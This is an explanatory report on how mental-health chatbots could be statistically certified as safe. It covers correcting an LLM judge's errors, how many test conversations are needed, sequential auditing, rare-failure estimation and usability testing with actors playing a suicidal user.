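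Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the US FDA wants graders to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. It quotes the agency as writing that these expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM." The source, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a discussion paper, not draft or final guidance. Taken literally, these expectations would stop an OpenAI model from grading a therapy app that runs on an OpenAI model. Innolitics adds that the judge should be checked against a sample graded by people. The firm sells this kind of testing, but the advice is sound because an independent judge can still grade responses incorrectly.

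### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once people have graded such a sample, a certifier can use it to correct the judge's count. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable conversations that it passes. The conversations it flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

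Solving for the true rate gives

true failure rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula was developed in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The formula assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

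Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 4% of 10,000 conversations. The estimated failure rate is 0.01 / 0.87, or about 1.1%. Of the 400 flagged conversations, about 103 are real failures and 297 are false alarms, and the judge has missed another 11 or 12 failures. The estimate changes little with the sensitivity but a lot with the specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated failure rate when the judge flags 4% |
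|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 3.4% |

As when counting users at risk, false alarms can outnumber real cases when real cases are rare. The certifier also knows the judge's specificity only approximately. If people grade 300 conversations as acceptable and the judge wrongly flags nine of them, the specificity in that sample is 0.97, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.944 to 0.984. Over that range, the estimated failure rate runs from zero to 2.7%.

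Grading more conversations with the same judge would hardly reduce the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues' formula for that uncertainty multiplies the error in the judge's sensitivity by the square of the failure rate, and the error in its specificity by the square of the success rate. With a failure rate of 1%, the weights are 0.0001 for sensitivity and 0.98 for specificity.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass mark for certification. With the judge in this example, a product that failed in exactly 1% of conversations would have 3.87% of them flagged. To be certified as failing in less than 1%, a product needs a flagged share far enough below 3.87% to allow for the uncertainty. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 conversations, but people have graded only 300 acceptable conversations and 30 failures to measure its errors. At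 95% confidence, the pass mark is then about 2.2%. Even a flawless chatbot would normally fail, because the judge would flag about 3% of its conversations by mistake.

The certifier also has to measure the judge's errors on the product being certified. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had one judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Fiedler shows that using one model's error rates to correct another's score can reverse their ranking. The judge's accuracy may also vary by model in VERA-MH, where GPT-4o's alpha with the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3. But the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, so its conversations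 may just have been easier to grade.

Updating the chatbot could cause the same problem. Suppose the new version's writing style raises the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.98, while the true failure rate stays at 1.1%. The judge would then flag 3% of conversations instead of 4%, and a developer who applies the old correction would conclude that failures have almost disappeared.

People can remove most of these problems by reading the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read 400 instead of 10,000, discard the 297 false alarms and confirm the 103 failures. Dividing 103 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives about 115 failures, or 1.1% again, and the calculation no longer uses the specificity. If the sensitivity were really 0.80, the estimate would rise only to 1.3%.

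The certifier still has to find out how many failures the judge misses. Testing the judge on a separate set with many known failures works better than taking a random sample, because only about one in 800 unflagged conversations would be a failure and a sample of 500 might well contain none. The known failures need to be no more obvious than the product's own. Reviewers of the flagged conversations will sometimes disagree, so three clinicians could vote on each one, and the certifier could publish how often the votes are split.

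## How many conversations are enough

Once the graders have decided which conversations failed, the certifier has to work out how reliable the resulting score is. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% mainly report the share of replies that passed or failed, typically without any range of uncertainty. Without that range, a perfect score on ten conversations looks the same as a perfect score on ten thousand. But a product that fails one time in ten has about a 35% chance of passing ten conversations in a row.

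### What a clean run proves

If a product fails in a share p of conversations, and the result of one conversation does not affect the next, the chance that n conversations all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To support a claim of 99% conformance, a product that fails 1% of the time or more must have only a small chance of passing the test, usually at most 5%. A product that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n conversations without a failure. Solving 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05 gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so the product needs 299 conversations without a failure. The certifier can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, meaning that a product with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. The chance that the product is safe also depends on how likely that seemed before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

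As a shortcut, n clean conversations support a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and auditors can also use it on real conversations after release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety benchmarks in general. A clean run of 520 prompts supports a limit of 0.57%. Each additional nine in the claim requires about ten times as many conversations, so 99.9% takes 2,995 and 99.99% takes 29,956.

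A test that allows no failures will often reject good products. A chatbot that fails once in 1,000 conversations, a tenth of the failure rate the 99% claim allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299. The certifier can allow a failure or two if the test is longer.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed for a 99% claim | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if it is 0.5% |
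|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

A product that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing any one of the three tests. But the developer has to choose a row before the test starts, because planning for 299 conversations, seeing one failure and then continuing to 473 gives the product two chances to pass.

The example claim about crisis contacts therefore needs at least 299 conversations in which an adult states suicidal intent. The 5% limit on over-escalation needs at least 59 separate conversations about ordinary distress. A limit of one in 10,000 on telling suicidal users which dose is lethal would need almost 30,000 more, so most of the testing would be for the rarest and worst failure. Existing test sets are too small even for the 99% claim. Handling all 200 vignettes in K-Bench perfectly would show only that a product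 fails less than 1.5% of the time.

Proving that a failure rate has fallen usually takes more data than proving that it is below a limit. Kaur calculates that a developer who has cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Ten runs of the same vignette

Running each of the 200 vignettes ten times would produce 2,000 conversations, but the ten runs of one vignette are not independent. If a chatbot understands Martin's remark about his sister's Sunday drive once, it will probably understand it again. So 2,000 clean conversations would not support a limit of 0.15%, as 2,000 independent ones would.

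The within-vignette correlation, r, measures this. At 0, a repeat tells the tester as much as a new vignette, and at 1 it tells the tester nothing. With m runs of each vignette, the number of runs has to be divided by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

With ten runs per vignette and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 2,000 runs carry as much information as about 364 independent conversations. Running each vignette 100 times would raise that only to 396. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that repeats of one item can never carry more information than 1/r independent observations, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is two per vignette. In that study, language models rated each item on one benchmark ten times, and the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent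 ratings.

The correlation between responses to the same prompt varies widely across other published tests. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The correlation was only 0.171, but with about 25 responses per prompt, the full set held only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model solved or failed the same problem all five times in about 80% of cases. Results can vary more by chance over a 20-turn conversation, so the correlation may be lower there. A certifier can estimate it from a pilot with two or three runs of each vignette, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

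They also split the uncertainty of a score into two parts:

variance of the score = (variance between cases + variance between repeats / R) / N

where N is the number of cases and R the number of runs of each. More repeats shrink only the second part, while more cases shrink both. In their data, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the range of uncertainty by at most 23%.

The figure of 364 is also too high when no run fails, because the test then provides no data from which to estimate the correlation. The chatbot might always fail on a few kinds of case that the sample missed, and then 2,000 runs provide no more evidence than 200. Kaur also warns that dividing by the design effect is only an approximation. A safer rule is to count vignettes instead of runs. If the certifier draws 299 different vignettes and the chatbot fails in none of the runs, the result supports the 99% claim whatever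 the correlation.

Repeats are still useful for finding failures that an average hides. Suppose a chatbot never fails on 95 of 100 vignettes but fails one time in five on the other five. Its average success rate is 99%, but somebody like Martin gets a bad response 20% of the time if his vignette is one of the five. A tester who runs each vignette once has a 33% chance of seeing no failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure on a vignette with a one-in-five failure rate, the tester must run it 14 times. A certifier could therefore use many vignettes to estimate the average, repeat the most dangerous ones, and set a separate limit on how often the chatbot may fail any one of those.

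Developers who repeat their tests also need to say whether they are counting prompts or responses. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports bad responses to four of 328 prompts (1.2%), with five responses sampled for each prompt. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the share of bad responses from the published figures.

### What the arithmetic assumes

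The formula treats the test conversations as a random draw from the conversations users will have. Suppose one in ten people who disclose a plan use slang that no vignette contains, and the chatbot misses every one of them. It could pass all 299 tests and still miss 10% of disclosures in use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. We should expect some difference, because those benchmarks contain requests for harmful content and the queries mostly came from ordinary use. The comparison still shows that a test can differ greatly from ordinary use without anyone noticing from the score.

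The product also has to stay the same throughout testing. *CELEUS* (2026), which develops ways to evaluate models with fewer graded examples, requires the model to be fixed before anyone draws the test cases. If a company updates its chatbot after 150 of 299 clean conversations, neither version has had enough tests, because each half supports a limit of only about 2%.

Finally, the developer must not keep retesting until the product passes. A product that fails just over 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-conversation test. If the developer can run 14 such tests and submit the best one, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%, and a reviewer who sees only the submitted result can't tell that the other 13 were run.

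Preregistration makes this kind of selection visible. Before the test, the developer registers the claim, the source of the vignettes, the number of conversations and the rule for passing. Afterwards, it has to report every registered test. Kaur recommends preregistration for AI safety tests, following medicine, where regulators came to require it for clinical trials. A certifier that runs the test itself needs a register less, but should still record failed applications. Otherwise a developer could change one sentence in the system prompt and apply again as if the product were new.

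Reusing the same vignettes for each application causes a related problem, because developers learn from the feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that with a small, fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only slowly with the number of submissions. With enough separate criteria, it may have to grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so 100 times as many submissions would need ten times as many cases. A certificate with separate limits for each kind of failure is closer to the second situation, which is another reason to draw new vignettes for every application.

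### Looking at the results early

A certifier may want to check the results as they arrive, since 20 conversations can be enough to show that a product is terrible. The usual calculation does not allow this. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst repeats an ordinary 5% test after every observation and stops at the first positive result. The chance of a false positive is about 24% by the 200th observation, and it approaches 100% if the analyst keeps testing indefinitely.

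Sequential tests account for the peeking. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes its test as a series of bets. In a simple version for the 99% claim, the tester starts with $1 and, at each conversation, bets all the money they have that the product fails less than 1% of the time. If the tester expects a good product to fail 0.2% of the time, each conversation without a failure multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, or about 1.008, and each failure multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. When the true failure rate is 1% or more, these bets make no profit on average, so the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20.

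The tester can therefore check the results after every conversation and certify the product as soon as the money reaches $20. If no conversation fails, this takes 373 conversations, 74 more than the fixed test, in exchange for being able to stop at any time. Each failure adds about 200. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) simulated tests with a 2% limit, checking the results every five samples up to 20,000, and found that two methods of this kind kept the rate of false certificates below 5%.

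A classic sequential test allows less freedom, because the tester must follow a stopping rule set in advance. It does not protect against a team that watches a dashboard and stops when it likes the result. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calculates that this kind of test needs about 58 sessions to tell 95% reliability from 85%, against 184 for a test with a fixed number of sessions. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the 184 comes from a cautious general formula and an exact calculation would give a lower number.

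Zhou and colleagues also let auditors choose each case based on earlier results. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot misses hints from older men can bet against that group next. The method sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. Finding such a weakness shows that the product is not reliable for everybody, but finding none doesn't show that it is, because the auditor may have looked in the wrong places. The results also can't provide the average failure rate that the example claim needs, because the auditor seeks out hard cases.

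### Certificates over prompts and conversations

Some researchers use "certification" to mean a statistical guarantee about a language model. Their methods could supply part of the evidence for certifying a chatbot in the ordinary sense.

*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies models against misuse over several turns. It links related questions in a network and defines rules for moving between them, so that every possible conversation has a known probability. It then draws 50 conversations at random, has GPT-4o judge the replies and calculates a 95% confidence interval for how often a conversation produces a catastrophic reply. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower end of the interval exceeded 70% in one set of cybercrime tests, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier were among the safest models. Even when none of the 50 conversations produced a catastrophic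 reply, the upper limit was 7.1%, so the method was better at showing that a model is unsafe than that it is safe.

A similar network for Martin could contain the different ways he might complain about sleep, mention his drinking and hint at his plan. The certificate would then cover every conversation the network can produce, including those nobody ran. It would still depend on the judge being right and on real people moving through the topics as the network does.

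*BEAVER* (2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the chance that the reply to a given prompt breaks a rule, without sampling replies. It uses 300 randomly drawn prompts to draw a conclusion about a defined population of prompts. Unlike the bounds for each prompt, which are certain, this conclusion is statistical, and it holds only for that population.

Safety guarantees for single replies weaken when they are combined to cover a whole conversation. If every reply has at least a 99% chance of being safe, the guarantee for 20 replies is only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping similar points in a conversation and modelling how the margin of safety changes between them. In experiments, six models were safer than their certified bounds, so a certifier who relied on the bounds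 might reject a product that is safe enough.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives a way to prove a lower bound on the chance that a model replies harmfully to a given prompt. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and so to each complete reply. The algorithm searches for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. If it finds three, with probabilities of 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.005%, the true chance of harm is at least 0.035%. The chance could be higher, because the search may have missed other harmful replies, so the bound could justify refusing a certificate but never granting one.

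The method also assumes that once a reply has become harmful, no later words can make it safe. That assumption fits a reply that names a lethal dose, but not one that lacks a crisis contact, because the next sentence may still provide one.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Ordinary sampling takes a very large number of replies to find failures that occur once in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 replies to each request were sampled randomly, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply.

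To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Harmful replies are common there, and each one gets a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If an unsafe version of the model writes a particular harmful reply one time in ten and the original writes it one time in 10,000, each such reply sampled from the unsafe version counts as one thousandth of a failure. Safe replies count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's failure rate. The method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, an outside certifier would need the developer to provide access to the model's internal workings, and the experiments used single messages instead of long conversations.

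The unsafe version also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If it hardly ever produces a kind of failure that the original produces, the estimate can be far too low, or can jump when one such reply appears with an enormous weight (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). For example, an unsafe version that readily names lethal doses might never gently agree with a user who says their family would be better off without them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an unsafe version by sampling only from the original model and spending more of the effort on partial replies that seem to be heading towards a failure.

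Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from tested messages to larger numbers of untested ones. They estimate the probability that each test message produces a bad reply. They then assume that, for the highest of these probabilities, p, −ln(−ln p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages. Suppose the worst message in 100 has a 0.1% chance of a bad reply and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The line then predicts a chance of about 4.6% for the worst in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

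When Jones and colleagues used 900 messages to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method worked for up to about 1,000 times as many messages as they had tested. An error that large is acceptable for a warning but not for a pass mark, because a true risk of 1% could be forecast as 0.1%. The forecast also assumes that test messages and real ones come from the same population, so it can't correct for slang missing from the test messages.

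### Where testing runs out

Engineers had a version of this argument about aircraft software more than 30 years ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) covers systems that must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. That is about 114,000 years, so no test could confirm the rate before the aircraft flew. Running several independently written programs together did not solve the problem, because showing that they failed independently would take just as long.

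Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know only that a system has run for some time without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running for as long again without failing. By the same reasoning, after 10,000 clean conversations with suicidal users, the chance that the next 10,000 will also be clean is about 50%. If ChatGPT has about 1.2 million conversations with such users a week, it would have the next 10,000 in about an hour and a half.

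The argument is weaker at the failure rates likely to appear in a chatbot certificate. Testers can run thousands of simulated conversations at once, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 is expensive but achievable. For one in a million, they would need about three million different cases without a failure. Kaur puts the practical limit at a somewhat higher rate. Suppose a tester is comparing two possible failure rates, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then 100,000 conversations without a failure reduce its odds against the lower rate by less than half. Well before testers reach that limit, the difference between simulated and real users probably matters more than the number of conversations. A developer who updates the model every few weeks also has to restart the count or justify carrying over the old results.

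A pass at an achievable rate still permits many failures:

| Certified failure limit | Clean conversations needed | Weekly failures permitted in 1.2 million at-risk conversations | Weekly failures permitted in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 12,000 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,200 | 2 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 120 | 0.2 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 12 | 0.02 |

These are upper limits, and a product that passes may fail much less often. To support a limit of one failure a week at ChatGPT's scale, a tester would need about 3.6 million conversations without a failure. Most failures would not lead to a death, but nobody knows what share would.

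### Choosing the acceptable rate

Someone has to choose the highest acceptable failure rate before statistics can show whether a product meets it. One option is to use the failure rate of human clinicians instead of a round number. A certifier could measure that rate by giving the same vignettes to crisis counsellors who reply by text, and require the chatbot to do at least as well when graders don't know who wrote the replies. But the clinicians who graded K-Bench often disagreed about how severe a suicide risk was, so the human rate would depend on who did the grading.

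Clinicians may also be the wrong comparison. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who took advice from chatbots had told nobody, so the alternative for some of them may be no help at all. But a chatbot's blind spot affects everyone who phrases a plan the same way, not just one counsellor's clients. A certifier could reasonably require a lower failure rate than a human's for that reason, or accept a higher one where no human is available.

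For the worst failures, such as helping somebody plan a suicide, many people would want zero tolerance. No test can establish a rate of zero, but a certifier can refuse a product after a single such failure. This rule needs a minimum number of conversations, because otherwise developers could improve their chances of passing by testing less. A product that names a lethal dose in one conversation out of 10,000 would pass a test of 299 conversations 97% of the time and a test of 29,956 only 5% of the time. The certificate should therefore state that testers saw no failure and give the upper limit on the failure rate that the test supports.

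Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe product is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds on whether the product is safe. The test then has to shift those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 conversations with no failures. At a tenth of those rates, it takes 9,204. The calculation requires the regulator to state its priorities openly, but the regulator must first decide which failure rate is unsafe.

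Weighing benefits against risks can help with that decision. Suppose 10,000 people tell each of two chatbots that they intend to kill themselves. The first chatbot talks with them, gets 2,000 to contact a service and gives 100 a bad response. The second is more cautious and sends a stock message, gets 1,000 to contact a service and gives 20 a bad response. A 0.5% limit on bad responses would exclude the first chatbot, even though it gets twice as many people to contact a service. If its 80 extra bad responses are merely cold, excluding it would probably be a mistake, but if they include lethal doses, few people would accept them in exchange for the extra contacts. Tests with simulated users cannot measure how many people would contact a service, so a certifier needs tests with real people before it can weigh the benefits against the risks.

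## Testing with people

A model that does well on its own can do badly once real people use it.

### Good answers that people could not use

The best evidence for this comes from general medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults short medical scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or no model. People without a model could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

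Working alone from the full text of the scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

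Information got lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. Across the whole study, the models brought up a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many users then left it out of their answers. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

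The usual tests did not predict any of this. In several cases a model scored above 80% on related exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Simulated users did better than real ones, and their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to real users' success in the same scenario.

All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A crisis line is also easier to pick out of a conversation than the right diagnosis among several. But these participants were calm and had nothing at stake, and they still tended to underestimate how serious the situation was, with or without a model.

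No study of the same design seems to exist for suicide risk. For personal problems, the closest is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), which compares people who get advice from a chatbot with people who only chat with one. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, people in the earlier study had 20-minute conversations and then reported following the advice on health, careers and relationships, but their wellbeing did not improve.

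*A brief therapeutic conversation with AI* reports two experiments in which 1,175 people described a personal problem to GPT-4 Turbo, which played a therapist for some and a neutral interviewer for the rest. People who talked to the "therapist" felt better about their problem, but they also became less inclined to rely only on human therapists. A grader who read only the model's replies would have seen neither effect. The second effect may harm somebody who needs a clinician, even if it's harmless for somebody with a minor worry.

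### How device makers test with users

Medical device makers have an established process for finding the mistakes people make when using a product. The international standard for this process is IEC 62366-1, which regulators in Europe and the UK widely accept, according to Emergo by UL's *US HFRD Usability Testing* (2023). The US counterpart is the FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). The FDA revised this guidance for the first time in August 2026, mainly to bring its definitions closer to those in the international standard. The consultancies Research Collective and Emergo by UL in *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) agree that the process has hardly changed.

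The manufacturer first describes who will use the device, where, and through what interface. The interface includes everything the user sees, hears or touches, including the packaging. The description of users covers their mental and emotional state, eyesight and reading skills. The manufacturer then lists the tasks and identifies the critical ones, which could cause serious harm if the user does them wrong or not at all. A use error is something the user does, or fails to do, that the manufacturer did not expect and that could cause harm, unless a device failure is the only cause.

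Early tests, called formative tests, use unfinished versions of the product, and participants may think aloud as they go. These tests are optional, but Emergo by UL warns that a device rarely passes the final test without them. In the final test, called human factors validation, people who resemble the real users perform every critical task with the finished product, in realistic conditions and without help. They may not think aloud, because people don't normally do that at home. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct user group, counts children and adults as separate groups, and generally excludes the company's own employees.

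In an invented example from the guidance, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Interviews afterwards reveal that all three misread the options on the screen, and that two others who made no mistake also found them confusing. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests again. If it had added a warning to the manual instead, it would still have needed another test to show that the warning worked.

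### What 15 people can find

The formula for clean test conversations also applies to tests with people. A problem that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of affecting at least one of 15 participants (1 − 0.9¹⁵), and one that affects 1% has a 14% chance. Even if all 15 participants succeed, the true failure rate could be up to 18% at 95% confidence, so the result does not support a claim of 99% success.

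The FDA calls usability testing "primarily a qualitative rather than a quantitative exercise" and uses it to look for the causes of errors, since a single confused participant can reveal a badly designed screen. The FDA's figure of 15 participants comes partly from a 2003 study of 60 software users, in which random groups of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that the 60 users had found, and 60 users would have missed most of the problems that affect one person in 1,000.

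The method is harder to apply to a chatbot than to an infusion pump, because most of a chatbot's interface is text that the model writes on the spot, so each participant sees a different interface. Suppose the model puts the crisis line in the middle of a long paragraph in one reply out of ten, and half of the people who get such a reply overlook it. The problem affects 5% of users, and a test with 15 people has only a 54% chance of catching it. A tester could improve those odds by searching the thousands of conversations with simulated users for the replies in which the crisis line is hardest to spot, and showing those to participants.

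For the same reason, a model update can count as a change of interface. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a town hall on a companion guidance, FDA staff gave the example of software that detects lesions in the gut. A manufacturer that improves the detection algorithm without changing the screens doesn't need to submit a new test with users, but one that replaces the monochrome screen on an infusion pump's programmer with a touchscreen does. A new language model changes both the algorithm and the words on the screen, so it seems closer to the touchscreen example.

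### Critical tasks for a chatbot

A user in danger has to do several things right after the chatbot has done its part.

| Critical task | Example of a use error | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the crisis message | The user scrolls past a number at the end of a long reply | Whether the participant taps or mentions it without a prompt |
| Understand it | The user thinks the line is only for people who have already hurt themselves | Whether the participant can explain who answers and what happens next |
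| Reach the service | The user texts a number that only takes calls | Whether the participant gets through |
| Recognise that the system is a machine | The user believes that somebody has read the conversation and is sending help | The answer to "Who else knows what you wrote tonight?" |
| Stop | The user keeps answering the chatbot's questions and never calls | Whether the participant leaves the conversation to make the call |

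The last task can conflict with Kaveladze and colleagues' advice that chatbots stay engaged with people in crisis. A chatbot that ends every reply with a caring question gives the user a reason to stay. Testers can check whether these questions also keep people from calling.

### Martin, played by an actor

A short protocol for Martin, the man whose sister drives over every Sunday, might run as follows.

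1. Five actors try an early version and think aloud. The designers fix whatever confuses them.
2. The manufacturer freezes the deployed configuration and defines success: the participant notices the crisis message, explains it correctly and gets through within five minutes.
3. Fifteen trained actors and 15 adults who have lived through a suicidal crisis learn Martin's story. They know that the test involves suicide, but not which part of the conversation matters.
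4. Each participant talks to the chatbot in their own words, in a dim room with a television on. The test phones reroute the crisis number to a stand-in line, so that no real caller has to wait.
5. If the chatbot has not picked up the hint about Martin's sister by the twelfth turn, the participant states the plan outright. If there is still no crisis message, the tester records a failure of the chatbot and not a use error.
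6. The tester watches without helping. Afterwards, each participant describes what they saw, what they expected to happen if they called, and who they thought was reading.

Suppose four of the 30 participants never see the number because the phone's keyboard covers it, and three see it but don't call because they expect the police to come. The first problem is easy to fix with a button above the keyboard. The second is harder because some crisis lines do send emergency services in rare cases. The message therefore can't promise that nobody will come, but it could explain what usually happens on a call. The manufacturer would then have to test both changes.

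Actors can play Martin consistently and without much risk to themselves. People who have been through a crisis can say whether they would have called in that state, and what would have stopped them. They need more protection than actors, including a clinician nearby, the freedom to stop at any point and a phone call the next day. Anyone who would rather not play Martin could comment on a recorded conversation instead.

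Nobody should run this test on people in crisis. They may be unable to consent, and the method requires the tester to watch without interfering, which would be indefensible if the participant were in danger. But people at risk can take part in clinical studies with close supervision. The FDA's summary of its November 2025 advisory meeting gives the example of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth. During its trial, staff monitored all messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary.

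So the final test will never include the people who matter most, and it probably makes the product look safer than it is. An actor who is rested and paid to concentrate will notice more than Martin would after an evening's drinking. If calm participants miss the crisis message, a certifier has good reason to refuse the certificate, but if they find it, that is weaker evidence that a desperate person would.

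### Do reminders work?

Many chatbots remind users that they are talking to a machine. At the FDA's meeting, the committee's chair, Ami Bhatt, asked Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the work on Therabot, whether such reminders stop people from treating a chatbot as human. Jacobson replied that Therabot's design continuously signals that it is a tool. When Bhatt asked Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association about alerts on a patient's dashboard, Trainum said that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox, a committee member, argued that reminders alone cannot overcome automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it. He thought regulators may have to limit what such systems can do. Jacobson agreed that users of a mental health tool will form a bond with it, but thought that a good design could direct the bond towards treatment instead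 of companionship.

Part of this disagreement is about what a reminder is for. Someone who believes a human is reading needs to be told otherwise, and one clear sentence may be enough. But people can know they are talking to a machine and still defer to it. One of Bean's participants justified a medical decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". That participant already knew it was an AI, so a reminder would hardly have helped.

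Frequent reminders may also weaken other warnings. In another of the FDA's invented examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating because there have been so many false alarms. If a chatbot adds a disclaimer and a hotline to every reply, users could learn to skip the hotline message even when they need it.

A certifier could test reminders directly by having the chatbot give actors a piece of plainly bad advice, with a reminder for half of them, and counting how many in each group follow it. If reminders cut the share who follow it from 40% to 20%, the study would need about 80 people in each group, rather than the usual 15, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

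### What changes after four weeks

All of these tests take an afternoon, but some of the harms that worry clinicians, such as dependence on a chatbot or withdrawal from other people, take weeks to develop. A reassuring reply may look kind on its own, for example, but constant reassurance can reinforce compulsions in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, *The Complexities of Governing Mental Health AI*, 2026).

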